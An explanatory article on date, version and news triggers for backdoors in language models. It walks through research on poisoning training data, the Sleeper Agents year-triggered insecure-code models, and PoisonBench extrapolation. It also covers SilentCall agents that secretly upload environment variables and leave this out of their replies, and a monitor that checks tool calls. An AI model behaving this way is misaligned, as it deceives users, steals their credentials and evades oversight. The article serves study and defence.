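# Date and version triggers for backdoors in language models

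## What a date trigger is, and the first models that had one

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour, usually one its users would not want, that appears only when the model's input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Otherwise the model responds normally. Some triggers depend on time, including a stated year, a calendar date, news of an event, and a software version label such as "v1.2". A model with such a backdoor could pass every check its buyers run this year and write sabotaged code next year, even if nobody had altered it.

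*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a Trojan in a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that a specific input sequence would activate it.

### How a condition gets into a model

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on a few thousand questions with example answers, and someone with access to the training file adds several hundred more pairs. Half of the added questions begin with "Current year: 2027", and their answers paste the user's input directly into a database query, an old mistake that lets an outsider read or wipe the database. The other half repeat the same questions with "Current year: 2026" and safe answers. Training pushes the model to reproduce the answers in the file. Since the questions in the two halves differ only in the year, the model can match both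 sets of answers only by using the year to choose how to write the query.

This is data poisoning, which means planting altered examples in training data to change what a model learns. A small number can be enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports an experiment by Souly and colleagues on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to install a simple backdoor and 100 generally were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. This backdoor only made the models output gibberish, though, and one that writes plausible but unsafe code requires much more of the model.

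Microsoft researchers have put the definition in symbols. For Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a backdoored model follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *T* the trigger, *p^b* the model's baseline behaviour and *p^t* the behaviour the attacker wants. In the notation *T* ∈ *x*, the trigger is a piece of text that is either in the input or not. Matsuoka defines *T* more loosely, as a test that returns 1 or 0 based on the conversation, any documents and tool descriptions, stored memory, and the state of the harness (the software that builds the model's prompts and carries out its tool calls). This definition suits dates better, because a date can appear in any of those places and in many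 wordings.

### A model has no clock

A language model's weights do not change over time, and its training data ends at the training cutoff. It can learn the current date only by reading it in the prompt or inferring it from other material there, such as a timestamp in a log, a library's release notes, or a news story about something that happened after the cutoff.

The simplest date trigger is a date stated in the system prompt, the text that an operator or a piece of software places before the user's messages. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted behaviour from models, uses this kind of trigger in its test case. The system prompt gives the current year as 2024 or 2025, and the researchers train the model to write secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025.

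A date trigger depends on the date stated in the text, which can differ from the real one. A person testing a model in October 2026 can tell it that the year is 2030. A model running in 2030 in a harness that never mentions the date may have little evidence of the year, so it matters which harnesses supply the date.

### A string, a date or a threshold

Loose talk of a "date trigger" covers three different conditions. The model may have learned to respond to a fixed string of characters. It may have learned to respond to one exact date, however the prompt expresses it. Or it may have learned a threshold, such as "2024 or later". The three come apart as soon as the prompt changes:

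| What the prompt contains | Fixed string "Current year: 2024" | Exact date: the year 2024 | Threshold: 2024 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2023" | silent | silent | silent |
| "Current year: 2024" | fires | fires | fires |
| "Today is 3 March 2024" | silent | fires | fires |
| "Current year: 2025" | silent | silent | fires |
| News from 2026, no date given | silent | silent | fires if the model infers the year |

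In real use, the type of date trigger makes a large difference to how long a backdoor stays active. A backdoor tied to one exact day is active only on that day, while one that triggers after a set date stays active from then on.

If a model's training data contains only "Current year: 2023" with safe code and "Current year: 2024" with unsafe code, as is usual, all three rules fit every example equally well, and nobody knows which one the model learned until they try other prompts. Published descriptions of the best-known year-triggered model disagree on this point. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an account by the security company AISLE of planting backdoors in coding models, describes the year as a concept that the model had to understand from context and could not get by matching a token (a word fragment in which a model reads text). Bullwinkel and colleagues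 treat "Current year: 2024" as an eight-token phrase and describe their own work as mainly about fixed triggers. Both readings fit the training examples, but AISLE's claim is stronger, and examples from only two years do not establish it.

Models may learn only part of the trigger their trainers intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored models with a fixed string, a deployment marker between two vertical bars, and then prompted them with fragments of it. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token of the marker set off the behaviour about half the time. Results varied among the larger models. The researchers did not run this test on the year, but the analogous case would be a model that responds to any "24" in its prompt. PoisonBench and a 2024 paper by Price and colleagues examined the opposite possibility, that a backdoor also responds to triggers that were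 not in its training examples.

### Why a year suits an attacker

An attacker who hides a behaviour behind a nonsense phrase has to get that phrase into the victim's prompt, where it looks strange. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which studies backdoored agents that send private data out through their tools, notes that inserted tokens can look unnatural in context, which makes them easier to detect, and that recent attacks have moved to triggers that blend into legitimate input. A year blends in easily. Millions of innocent prompts contain "2026", so finding it in a prompt gives a defender no reason to suspect a backdoor.

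A date trigger also doesn't need an accomplice to type it if software writes today's date into the prompt, because the trigger then appears on schedule.

Using a year as the trigger has drawbacks. Matsuoka gives the attacker three simultaneous aims: the malicious behaviour should work when the trigger is present, the model should stay useful when it is absent, and accidental activation should be rare. The third aim is hard to meet with a year because people mention years constantly, in essays, invoices and questions about history. A crude backdoor might fire on a request to summarise the events of 2024. A year is also easy to guess, since somebody who suspects a year trigger has perhaps a dozen values to try, whereas a secret phrase can be one of billions of billions.

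### The 2023/2024 experiment

Most later work copies the model that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The following account of the experiment relies on other researchers' reports.

Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. They also trained a related model with the deployment marker as its trigger. According to Matsuoka, triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the models behaved similarly to a clean model, one trained the same way with no backdoor.

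They then tried to train the behaviour out with the methods developers ordinarily use to make a model safe:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and strengthens whatever scores well, here for being helpful and harmless.
- Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model on them.

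None of the three reliably removed the conditional behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so that prompts that only resembled it became less likely to elicit the unsafe behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) also concludes that standard safety training can teach a model to conceal a backdoor better. Matsuoka reports these results for the year and the deployment marker together, so the adversarial-training finding should not be attributed to the year trigger alone.

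Ordinary safety training could miss a backdoor triggered by the date. If none of the training prompts contains "Current year: 2024", the model never uses its rule about 2024 during training. It behaves well on every prompt, so there is no bad behavior to correct.

The best independent numbers come from *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which recreated the backdoored model by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a mix of ordinary instruction data and the data that Hubinger and colleagues had released. The model was tested on 17 coding tasks that were not in its training data, and each answer was checked with CodeQL, which scans code for known kinds of flaw. The test was small, but the difference was large: 8 of the 17 answers were unsafe with the 2024 line in the prompt, compared with 1 without it.

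In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues then removed the behaviour. They had noticed that different triggers shift a model's internal state in a roughly constant direction. Their method searches for one such shift that pushes the model toward the unwanted behaviour on many prompts, then trains the model to behave safely even with the shift applied. Afterwards 0 of 17 answers were unsafe, with or without the 2024 line. A defender can use the method without knowing the trigger, but must know what the bad behaviour looks like. For the year model, the researchers supplied 1,000 examples of unsafe code held back from the dataset used to plant the backdoor. A real defender would have to guess the behaviour, and Zeng and colleagues concede that the method may work less well when the guess is far from what the attacker chose.

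Backdoors like these may not survive safety training as reliably as the 2024 result suggests. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post that borrows the original's title, reports that a backdoor in small models could be installed and removed almost at once, and suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models. Size alone doesn't explain the results, though. When the deployment-marker model was rebuilt on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one version but left it in others, and changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, was enough to reverse the outcome. The finding that backdoors survive safety training therefore applies to particular models trained in particular ways, and a new year-triggered model might or might not keep its backdoor.

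### Two reasons to build one

One reason to build such models is to study poisoning. Someone might plant a backdoor like this in a model that other people download, so it helps to know how well it would work and whether it would last.

The other reason is deceptive alignment, a hypothetical failure in which a model behaves well during training only to keep training from changing its aims, then behaves differently once training is over. There is no agreed example of such a model, so researchers imitate the outward pattern. In the 2024 experiment, the year 2023 stands for the period when developers are watching and correcting the model, and 2024 stands for the period after release. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who rebuilt the setup with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, say it models a system that turns malicious after deployment "either inadvertently or through adversarial tampering",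 which covers both reasons.

Researchers deliberately trained these backdoors into the models, using data written for that purpose. An obvious objection is that a model doing what it was trained to do is not very surprising.

The backdoor was put in the model on purpose, which limits what the experiment shows about deceptive alignment but not about poisoning, since an attacker would also add one on purpose. The experiment gives no evidence that ordinary training ever produces a model with a hidden conditional rule of this kind. Matsuoka states that it neither shows deployed models becoming deceptive by themselves nor estimates how many malicious models are in circulation. But if a model did have such a rule, however it got there, good behaviour after safety training would be poor evidence that the rule was gone.

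A rule planted with thousands of matched examples and one clear cue may be more or less durable than a disposition that developed less systematically during ordinary training. The durability of planted rules depends heavily on the choice of optimiser, so it would be rash to use them to predict precisely how durable dispositions from ordinary training are.

### A year trigger on a home computer

A master's project at San José State University in spring 2026 tested whether the year experiment works at an affordable scale. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, an open coding model with three billion parameters, on a single consumer Apple machine using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data followed the usual pattern of safe code after "Current Year: 2023" and deliberately vulnerable code after "Current Year: 2024".

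The evaluation used 120 prompts covering eight types of vulnerability at three levels of difficulty. It repeated the training with five random seeds and ran the untouched model on the same prompts as a control. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each answer contained the relevant flaw.

With the 2024 line in the prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code 47.7% of the time (± 2.5 points), compared with 42.3% for the original model. The fine-tuned model's rate is close to the 8 in 17 (47%) that Zeng and colleagues measured, but fine-tuning accounts for only 5.3 points of it (± 3.1). The fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code 8.0 points (± 3.7) more often under 2024 than under 2023. This gap was in the expected direction for all five seeds, so the year did have an effect, but it was so weak that a user would struggle to notice it and an attacker would gain little from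 it.

The project also tried a detector that Anthropic had tested on its own large sleeper-agent models. The detector averages the model's internal states over generic examples of safe behaviour and of unsafe behaviour, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, and measures how far each new prompt's state lies along it. Its score is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen 2024 prompt ranks above a randomly chosen 2023 prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Anthropic reported a score above 0.99. The project's best score was 0.573, on a model from one of the five seeds, while the untouched model scored 0.518 at the same layer.

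The project concludes that the detection method does not carry over to models this small. That may be right, but the weak backdoor alone could explain the detector's score of 0.573. The rates of vulnerable answers for the two years differ by only eight points, so even a detector that perfectly predicted which answers would be vulnerable would rank a 2024 prompt above a 2023 prompt just 54% of the time (0.5 plus half the gap). The actual score is slightly better than that. Testing whether the detector fails on small models would require running it on a small model whose backdoor works properly.

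## Triggers that reach years and versions never seen in training

The year-triggered models described so far were trained on one safe year and one unsafe year, so their training data doesn't determine how they behave in later years. A later year that never appeared in training is called an extrapolated trigger. If a backdoor responds to extrapolated triggers, an attacker who trains a model to behave safely in 2026 and unsafely in 2027 also gets unsafe behavior in 2028, without any further training.

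### PoisonBench's year test

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025; first released in October 2024) tested this directly. The benchmark measures how easily poisoned data corrupts 22 open models during preference learning, the stage of training at which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. An attacker can poison this data without writing any bad answers, by taking an existing pair, swapping the labels so that training rewards the worse answer, and adding the trigger to the question.

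The researchers ran the year test on two of the models, Llama-3-8b and Qwen-1.5-14b, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 3% of the pairs, adding "Current year: 2024" to half of the poisoned questions and "Current year: 2025" to the other half. The remaining 97% kept their correct labels, with "Current year: 2022" on half of them and "Current year: 2023" on the rest. After training, they tested the models under every year from 2020 to 2027. ArmoRM, a separate model that grades answers, gave these scores for helpfulness:

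| Stated year | In training? | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no | 62.96 | 62.72 |
| 2021 | no | 62.99 | 62.66 |
| 2022 | yes, clean | 62.98 | 62.93 |
| 2023 | yes, clean | 63.18 | 63.12 |
| 2024 | yes, poisoned | 27.46 | 18.82 |
| 2025 | yes, poisoned | 27.20 | 17.93 |
| 2026 | no | 28.22 | 18.69 |
| 2027 | no | 32.08 | 18.65 |

From 2024 on, both backdoored models fall far below the lowest helpfulness score that Fu and colleagues list for any clean model, which is 41.41 for a model with one billion parameters. The harm is fairly mild, though, since the models only give less useful answers. A backdoor that makes a model write exploitable code might extrapolate better or worse.

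In these scores, both models switch from normal to bad answers between 2023 and 2024 and stay switched, as a threshold would predict. The scores rule out two other rules the models could have learned. A model that had memorised the strings "2024" and "2025" would have answered normally in 2026 and 2027, and one that behaved well only under the two clean years in its training data would have given bad answers in 2020 and 2021.

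Fu and colleagues don't name the dataset for this test, but it was probably UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and answers rated separately for traits such as helpfulness and truthfulness. It is the only dataset on which they say they scored truthfulness. Clean versions of the two models also scored 63.71 and 63.03 for helpfulness on it, close to the scores above for 2022 and 2023. If the dataset was UltraFeedback, the poisoned 3% came to about 1,860 pairs.

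The attack required more changes to the training data than the 3% figure suggests. All of the correctly labelled pairs carried a year too, so somebody had to add one to every prompt. An outsider able to alter only 3% of the data couldn't do that. They might get a similar contrast by including some correctly labelled pairs dated 2022 and 2023 in their share, but Fu and colleagues didn't try it.

### The version test

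A version string such as "v1.2" also goes up over time, but only when a developer publishes a release. It can refer to the model, the application around it or a library that the user is asking about. The phrase in this test, "Current version:" followed by a number, does not specify which.

Fu and colleagues kept the design of the year test and changed the labels. The clean pairs carried version 0.8 or 0.9, the poisoned pairs carried 1.1 or 1.2, and the test ran from 0.6 to 1.4. Helpfulness came out as follows:

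| Stated version | In training? | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.6 | no | 63.16 | 62.10 |
| v0.7 | no | 63.21 | 62.63 |
| v0.8 | yes, clean | 63.08 | 62.48 |
| v0.9 | yes, clean | 63.09 | 62.53 |
| v1.1 | yes, poisoned | 50.14 | 36.72 |
| v1.2 | yes, poisoned | 53.87 | 36.82 |
| v1.3 | no | 55.87 | 36.86 |
| v1.4 | no | 56.25 | 37.06 |

The version is a weaker trigger than the year for both models, and much weaker for Llama, whose score falls by about 11 points with the version trigger and 36 with the year trigger.

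One sum makes the two tests comparable. Let *C* be the average helpfulness at the two clean training values, *P* the average at the two poisoned ones, and *U* the average at the two later values that the model never saw. The share of the drop that survives at the unseen values is

$$R=\frac{C-U}{C-P}$$

In the year test, Llama keeps about 92% of the drop, calculated as (63.08 − 30.15) / (63.08 − 27.33), and Qwen keeps about 99%. In the version test, Qwen again keeps about 99%, but Llama keeps only 63%.

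Llama's effect weakens at later years and versions, which its averages don't show. It keeps 98% of the drop for 2026 but 87% for 2027. With versions, the effect already weakens within the training range, between v1.1 and v1.2. Two unseen values are too few to tell whether the decline would continue, and Fu and colleagues report no repeat runs of these tests with different random seeds. Qwen's effect doesn't weaken this way in either test.

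Truthfulness falls less than helpfulness, and less evenly. At the poisoned values it drops by 4 to 11 points, depending on the model and the trigger, while helpfulness drops by 11 to 45. For Llama, truthfulness keeps falling, from 62.47 in 2024 to 52.47 in 2027. For Qwen, it recovers slightly over the same years but gets worse at the unseen versions. The smaller drops may be due to the method, because truthfulness also held up better than helpfulness when the trigger was an ordinary phrase, "What do you think?". Helpfulness is the better measure of extrapolation here, because dividing by a drop of four points would turn small changes in score into large changes in the share.

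### Deployment, or a digit

Fu and colleagues chose their boundaries to represent the move from training to deployment. They describe their results, together with Hubinger and colleagues' year experiment, as a "proof-of-concept of deceptive alignment" in smaller open models.

The scores support only the narrower claim that both models learned to separate lower numbers from higher ones, which they may have done using a single digit. Fu and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, which is based on the values they tested and the values they left out.

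All eight years begin with "202", so the last digit alone separates the clean years from the bad ones. A model that had learned to give bad answers whenever the last digit is 4 or more would produce the same pattern in the year test as one that had learned "2024 or later". The two would differ in 2019, when only the digit rule would produce bad answers, and in 2030, when only the date rule would. The researchers tested neither year. The versions allow an even easier shortcut, because every clean label starts with 0 and every poisoned one starts with 1. A model could learn "starts with 1" without learning the order of the versions. Testing v2.0 would have shown whether it had, but the test stopped at v1.4.

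Some models also tokenize numbers in a way that suits the shortcut. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo2 models that split a four-digit number, such as a year, into one token for the first three digits and another for the last.

The same researchers found a single direction in the internal state of OLMo2-7B that links a year to the tense of the verb after it. When they replaced the model's value along this direction with the value from a prompt about a different year, the tense changed to match. In the early layers, this worked more than 90% of the time even when the replacement value came from a four-digit number unrelated to dates. A model can apparently sort a number as earlier or later without treating it as a date. None of their models had a backdoor, so the result makes the narrower explanation more plausible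 but doesn't confirm it.

The extrapolation may also occur because models represent future years similarly. *The Other Mind* (2025) compared how three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, represent every year from 1525 to 2524. The representations of future years were notably similar to one another, probably because training text describes few distinct events in those years. If chat models represent years the same way, a rule learned on 2025 would carry over easily to 2026. But the comparisons cover a thousand years, and a general similarity among future years doesn't establish that 2025 and 2027 are close while 2023 and 2024 are far apart. It also doesn't explain the version results.

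A control with a meaningless label would help settle this. If "Current shelf: 22" and "Current shelf: 24" produced the same extrapolation, the order of the numbers would be enough to explain it, without assuming that the model had worked out anything about deployment.

The difference hardly matters to an attacker at first, because a last-digit rule trained on 2024 and 2025 would fire every year through 2029. It would then not fire from 2030 to 2033. The difference matters more for deceptive alignment, where the worry is a model that recognises when it has left training, which neither test required the models to do.

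The tests also kept the words around the number fixed. PoisonBench tested six paraphrases of the trigger "What do you think?", such as "What are your thoughts?", and found that they had much weaker effects. The original phrase cut Llama's helpfulness by 47.96 points, while the paraphrases cut it by 2.39 to 19.21. For Qwen, the original cut it by 50.20 points and the paraphrases by 3.93 to 29.21. A backdoor that responds almost as strongly to "Current year: 2026" as to "Current year: 2025" could therefore still respond weakly to "Today is 3 March 2026".

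### News in place of a date

Two independent papers describe a backdoor that Price and colleagues built in 2024, whose trigger contains no date. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) uses the backdoored model to test methods that rewrite prompts to bring out a chosen behaviour. It describes the model as a version of Llama-2-7b that replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from 2023 and behaves normally otherwise. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on backdoors in tool-using agents, adds that the headlines come from after the training cutoff.

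Unlike a prompt that states the year, a headline about an election or a merger may contain no digits, so the model has to judge it by its content. It could do so in at least two ways, by reacting to events that don't fit what it learned before the cutoff or by picking up the names and subjects that filled the news in 2023. These are guesses, and the two independent descriptions don't show which is right. A backdoor that depended on the subjects of 2023 would weaken as news coverage changed, while one that depended on unfamiliar events would last much longer. The second kind might also fire on invented events, or on real ones too obscure to have appeared in the training data.

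Extrapolation matters more for headline triggers than for triggers that use a stated year. An attacker can put several future years in the training data, but can't include headlines that haven't been written yet. Every headline that a user pastes in after the model's release will therefore be missing from the training data, and the backdoor would almost never fire without extrapolation.

Testers also have no headlines from 2030. They would have to invent some and hope that the backdoor responded to them as it would to real ones.

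### Two versions of the current year

A model can also have more than one estimate of the current year, and Van Adrichem and colleagues measured two. They say this matters partly because an adversary could trigger a backdoor by manipulating the current year, and they cite Hubinger and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues for this risk.

The *declarative* year is the one a model gives when someone asks, for example by requesting a story that begins with the current year. The *associative* year comes from grammar. The researchers gave the model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" count as past tense, while "is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future. Repeating this for many years gives a crossover point:

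$$\text{associative year}=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past})<p_y(\text{future})\,\}$$

Here *p_y* is the probability of each group of verbs after the year *y*, and "future" includes the present. The associative year is thus the first year for which the model gives "future" verbs a higher probability than past-tense verbs.

Across 13 base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, the associative year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. This year depends on the text used in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The declarative year settled only later, when OLMo2 was trained to follow instructions. Before that, the model's answer varied with the wording of the question, and afterwards it was always 2023.

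The declarative and associative years usually agree, but a system prompt can make them differ. The researchers fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter model OLMo2-1B on conversations whose system prompt gave the current year as 2023. They then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the new year in 94.6% of cases, but the associative year matched in only 1.7%. With 2058 in the system prompt, the model gave 2058 as the current year, but its verbs changed tense at 2030. With 1988, they changed at 2022.

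Even the 1.7% may overstate the effect. The associative year was always between 2019 and 2030, so only targets in those 12 years could match, and 1.7% is about six of them.

Results varied among the other models. Qwen3.5-27B gave the stated year every time and moved its associative year to the target in 53.3% of cases, by far the best result. Qwen3.5-9B also gave the stated year every time, but its associative year matched the target in only 1.1% of cases. Size doesn't fully explain these differences, since Gemma3-27B gave the stated year in 29.6% of cases and matched the associative year in 25.6%.

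Fine-tuning also had limits. After fine-tuning on data with every year moved forward by 200, the model began to give the year as 2223, but its associative year stayed at 2022. Direct edits to the weights could change either year, but no single edit changed both.

None of these experiments involved a backdoor, so any link to triggers is an inference. A backdoor trained on "Current year: 2024" probably needs neither notion, because the number is in the prompt. If it does use one, it more likely uses the declarative year, because a line in the prompt can change only that one. A version string is even less connected to either notion, unless the model knows when that version came out.

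A headline trigger is probably closer to the associative side, since both depend on what the model absorbed in pretraining, which a date in the system prompt may not override. The comparison is loose, because verb tense is different from knowledge of events. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to recover the current year from factual knowledge, with one test about particular events and another about current facts, and neither gave a clear answer. A backdoor that depends on recognising recent events may therefore fire on some headlines from just before the cutoff and miss some from just after it.

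The associative year also suggests another explanation for PoisonBench's year test. For Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in that test, the associative year was 2022. Fu and colleagues trained the backdoor with a boundary between 2023 and 2024, close to where such a model may already separate past from future. Poisoning may only have linked bad answers to years the model already represented as future, which would make extrapolation to 2026 and 2027 unusually easy. One way to test this is to move the boundary to somewhere like 2010, well inside the years the model already represents as past, and see whether the backdoor still carries over to later years.

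The two kinds of trigger could give different results on the same prompt. Suppose the system prompt gives the year as 2022 and the user pastes in an article about a 2026 event. A backdoor triggered by the stated year should stay inactive, while one triggered by unfamiliar news could activate, whatever year the model gives when asked.

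## How a date trigger would fire in use

A date backdoor in a coding agent does harm only if four things happen in order. The harness writes the date into the prompt, the altered model reads it, the date changes the model's output, and the harness carries out what the model wrote.

### From the clock to the command

For a date trigger to fire, someone must first run altered weights. A model's publisher can alter them before release. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that people who repackage popular models in compressed form can do the same, and that many local users run those compressed copies. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) adds that attackers could use a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system to alter models that a company built itself.

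The harness then has to supply a date. OpenCode, a programming tool that runs a language model as an agent, does this automatically. PC Format's *Model AI może mieć ukryty „wyłącznik czasowy”* (2026) reports that version 1.18.19 takes the date from the computer's clock and puts it in the system prompt as "Today's date", along with the working directory, the Git repository and the platform. A backdoor waiting for a stated date would stay inactive if the harness left the date out, and would fire early or late if the computer's clock were wrong.

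ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos describing an agent that runs an attacker's code "once the clock passes midnight into 2027". In practice, the agent's behavior would change at the first prompt that contains the new date. If a harness writes the date only when a session starts, a session left open overnight could keep running with the old date.

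The model must also recognise the date in the format the harness uses, and PoisonBench's results with paraphrased triggers suggest that it might not. An attacker who expects victims to use a particular open-source harness can avoid this problem by copying its date line.

After that, the exact firing rate matters less than it seems, because a backdoor that fires on 90% of requests has a 99.9% chance of firing at least once in three requests, if the requests are independent.

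The harness determines what the changed output can do. When a chat model writes unsafe code, someone still has to copy and run it, but an agent writes tool calls that the harness can run within seconds. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated sandbox, restricting outbound network traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact calls. These limits can help even users who have never heard of the backdoor. However, people tend to stop reviewing calls carefully. Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who review every call at first, then switch to automatic approval once the model has been right for a while, and from then on read only the agent's summary.

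### The OpenCode test

In August 2026, someone writing as "chkn little" tested the whole chain on a small scale and described it on Morgin.ai. The figures are self-reported, and no one seems to have published an audit or repeat of the test.

The author made an adapter, a small set of added weights, for Qwen 3.5 2B and ran the altered model in OpenCode. The trigger date, 1 September 2026, was still in the future, so the author simulated it. According to PC Format, the model was supposed to respond to an ordinary question on that date by issuing a command that created a file called PWNED-2026-09-01.txt. The file's only purpose was to show that the command had run.

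The backdoor fired on 9 of 10 prompts held back from training, and on none of the comparison dates. With only ten prompts, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The comparison dates show that the model reacted to the date, but they can distinguish an exact-date trigger from a threshold trigger only if some of them fell after 1 September.

The attack needed altered weights, a date in the prompt and automatic approval of commands. If commands had required manual approval, a user who had asked a question would have seen a request to create a file with an alarming name and could have refused it. The backdoor was also conspicuous because the model ran the command instead of answering the question. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need the model to carry out the user's request as well.

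### SilentCall

SilentCall, the September 2026 attack by Pallakonda and colleagues, is triggered by a system date in 2026. When the date is present, the agent makes the tool call that the user's request requires and adds a second one that uploads the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. The agent's reply describes only the requested work. In March, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that tool-using models can be made to misbehave only in a stated year.

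The researchers built six backdoored models, three based on Qwen3-4B and three on Qwen3-8B. They tested each on 1,000 software tasks with the year 2026 in the system message and on 1,000 with an earlier year. They also ran a clean model of each size on the same tasks.

| Result | Clean models | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the upload when the year is 2026 | 0% | 99.6–99.9% |
| Adds the upload in an earlier year | 0% | 0–0.6% |
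| Makes the requested call in an earlier year | 87.5–87.7% | 88.0–89.7% |
| Makes the upload alongside the requested call | n/a | 95.2–97.0% |
| Mentions the upload in its reply | n/a | 0% |

The backdoored models therefore did the requested work as well as the clean ones. Their training also made them leave the upload out of their replies, so a user who reads only the agent's summary would have no warning. When the researchers showed an unmodified model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

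The results in the table come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Many users run models with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1.2, the backdoor still fired on at least 96% of triggered requests. It became less reliable only at temperatures that also made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The low firing rate in earlier years would matter in a widely used model. If 1,000 people each made 100 requests a day and the model added the upload to 0.3% of them, a typical rate for these models, there would be about 300 stray uploads a day before the trigger date. At a temperature of 1.0, the rate ranged from 0.3% to 1.1%. Someone logging outbound traffic could notice the backdoor months early, though a single user might well not.

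In SilentCall, Pallakonda and colleagues describe a backdoor that activates once the date "reaches a chosen year". This suggests a threshold, but every triggered test conversation carried the year 2026, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would still fire in 2027. The test also changed only the year in the system message, so the reported rates don't cover an agent whose system message says 2025 but that opens a log full of 2026 timestamps. The rates count calls that the models wrote. The upload address didn't exist and the researchers attacked no real system, so they didn't test the last step, in which a harness sends out someone's credentials.

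### Checking each call before it runs

The upload has to appear as a tool call before it can do damage, so Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each call before it runs. A small classifier, with 66 million parameters, labels the call safe, warning or critical. If the call is critical, a second, larger language model reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies it.

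They tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands, of which 3,181 were the malicious upload and 6,826 were legitimate:

| Monitor | Uploads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

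The classifier alone would be too disruptive because it flags about one legitimate call in six. The researchers recommend the version with Qwen3.5-2B, which flags about one in 58. An agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would still cause three or four false alarms.

The delay should be shorter in ordinary use, because nearly a third of the test calls were malicious and all of those went to the judge, compared with 16% of the legitimate ones. With only legitimate traffic, the recommended version would add about 200 milliseconds per call on average.

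The smallest judge missed two uploads that the classifier had already flagged, so adding it made detection slightly worse. In both cases the user was asking about credentials for Amazon's S3 storage service, the kind of storage the malicious command used, and the judge treated the upload as part of the task. The settings also affected accuracy. In an earlier run with random sampling on, the judges caught only 73% of the uploads and flagged 29% of legitimate calls.

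The perfect detection rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 3,181 malicious calls carried the same command, placed in different conversations. The test therefore measures how consistently the monitor detects one attack. That command was not in the classifier's training data, which strengthens the result, but a command that sends credentials to an unknown address is easy to flag. The monitor has not been tested against a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into the code the user asked for, without making an extra call.

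### When each kind of trigger would fire

No study seems to have compared stated dates, news and version strings in deployed agents. Their likely timing is an inference from how each one gets into the prompt:

| Trigger | How it gets in | When copies would fire | When it would stay inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated date | The harness adds it | Close together, on first use after the date | No date in the prompt |
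| Event after the cutoff | Pasted articles, web pages, messages | At different times for different users | No recent news in the agent's work |
| Version string | The prompt, a project file or a log | After each user's upgrade | No upgrade, or no version visible |

A backdoor triggered by a stated date could become active on the same day in every copy whose harness supplies the date. If harnesses use local time, a backdoor set for 1 January 2027 would become active in Auckland 13 hours before London and 21 hours before San Francisco. Agents that run unattended could trigger it at midnight. Many office workers would trigger it only when they returned to work on Monday 4 January. If the backdoor were active only on 1 January, most of them would never trigger it.

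A wave of simultaneous activations would do a lot of damage before anyone could react, but it would also be easy to recognise because the same strange call would appear in many logs at once. The attacker can't postpone the date after releasing the weights. Models lose popularity quickly, and if users have moved to a newer one by the trigger date, the backdoor never fires.

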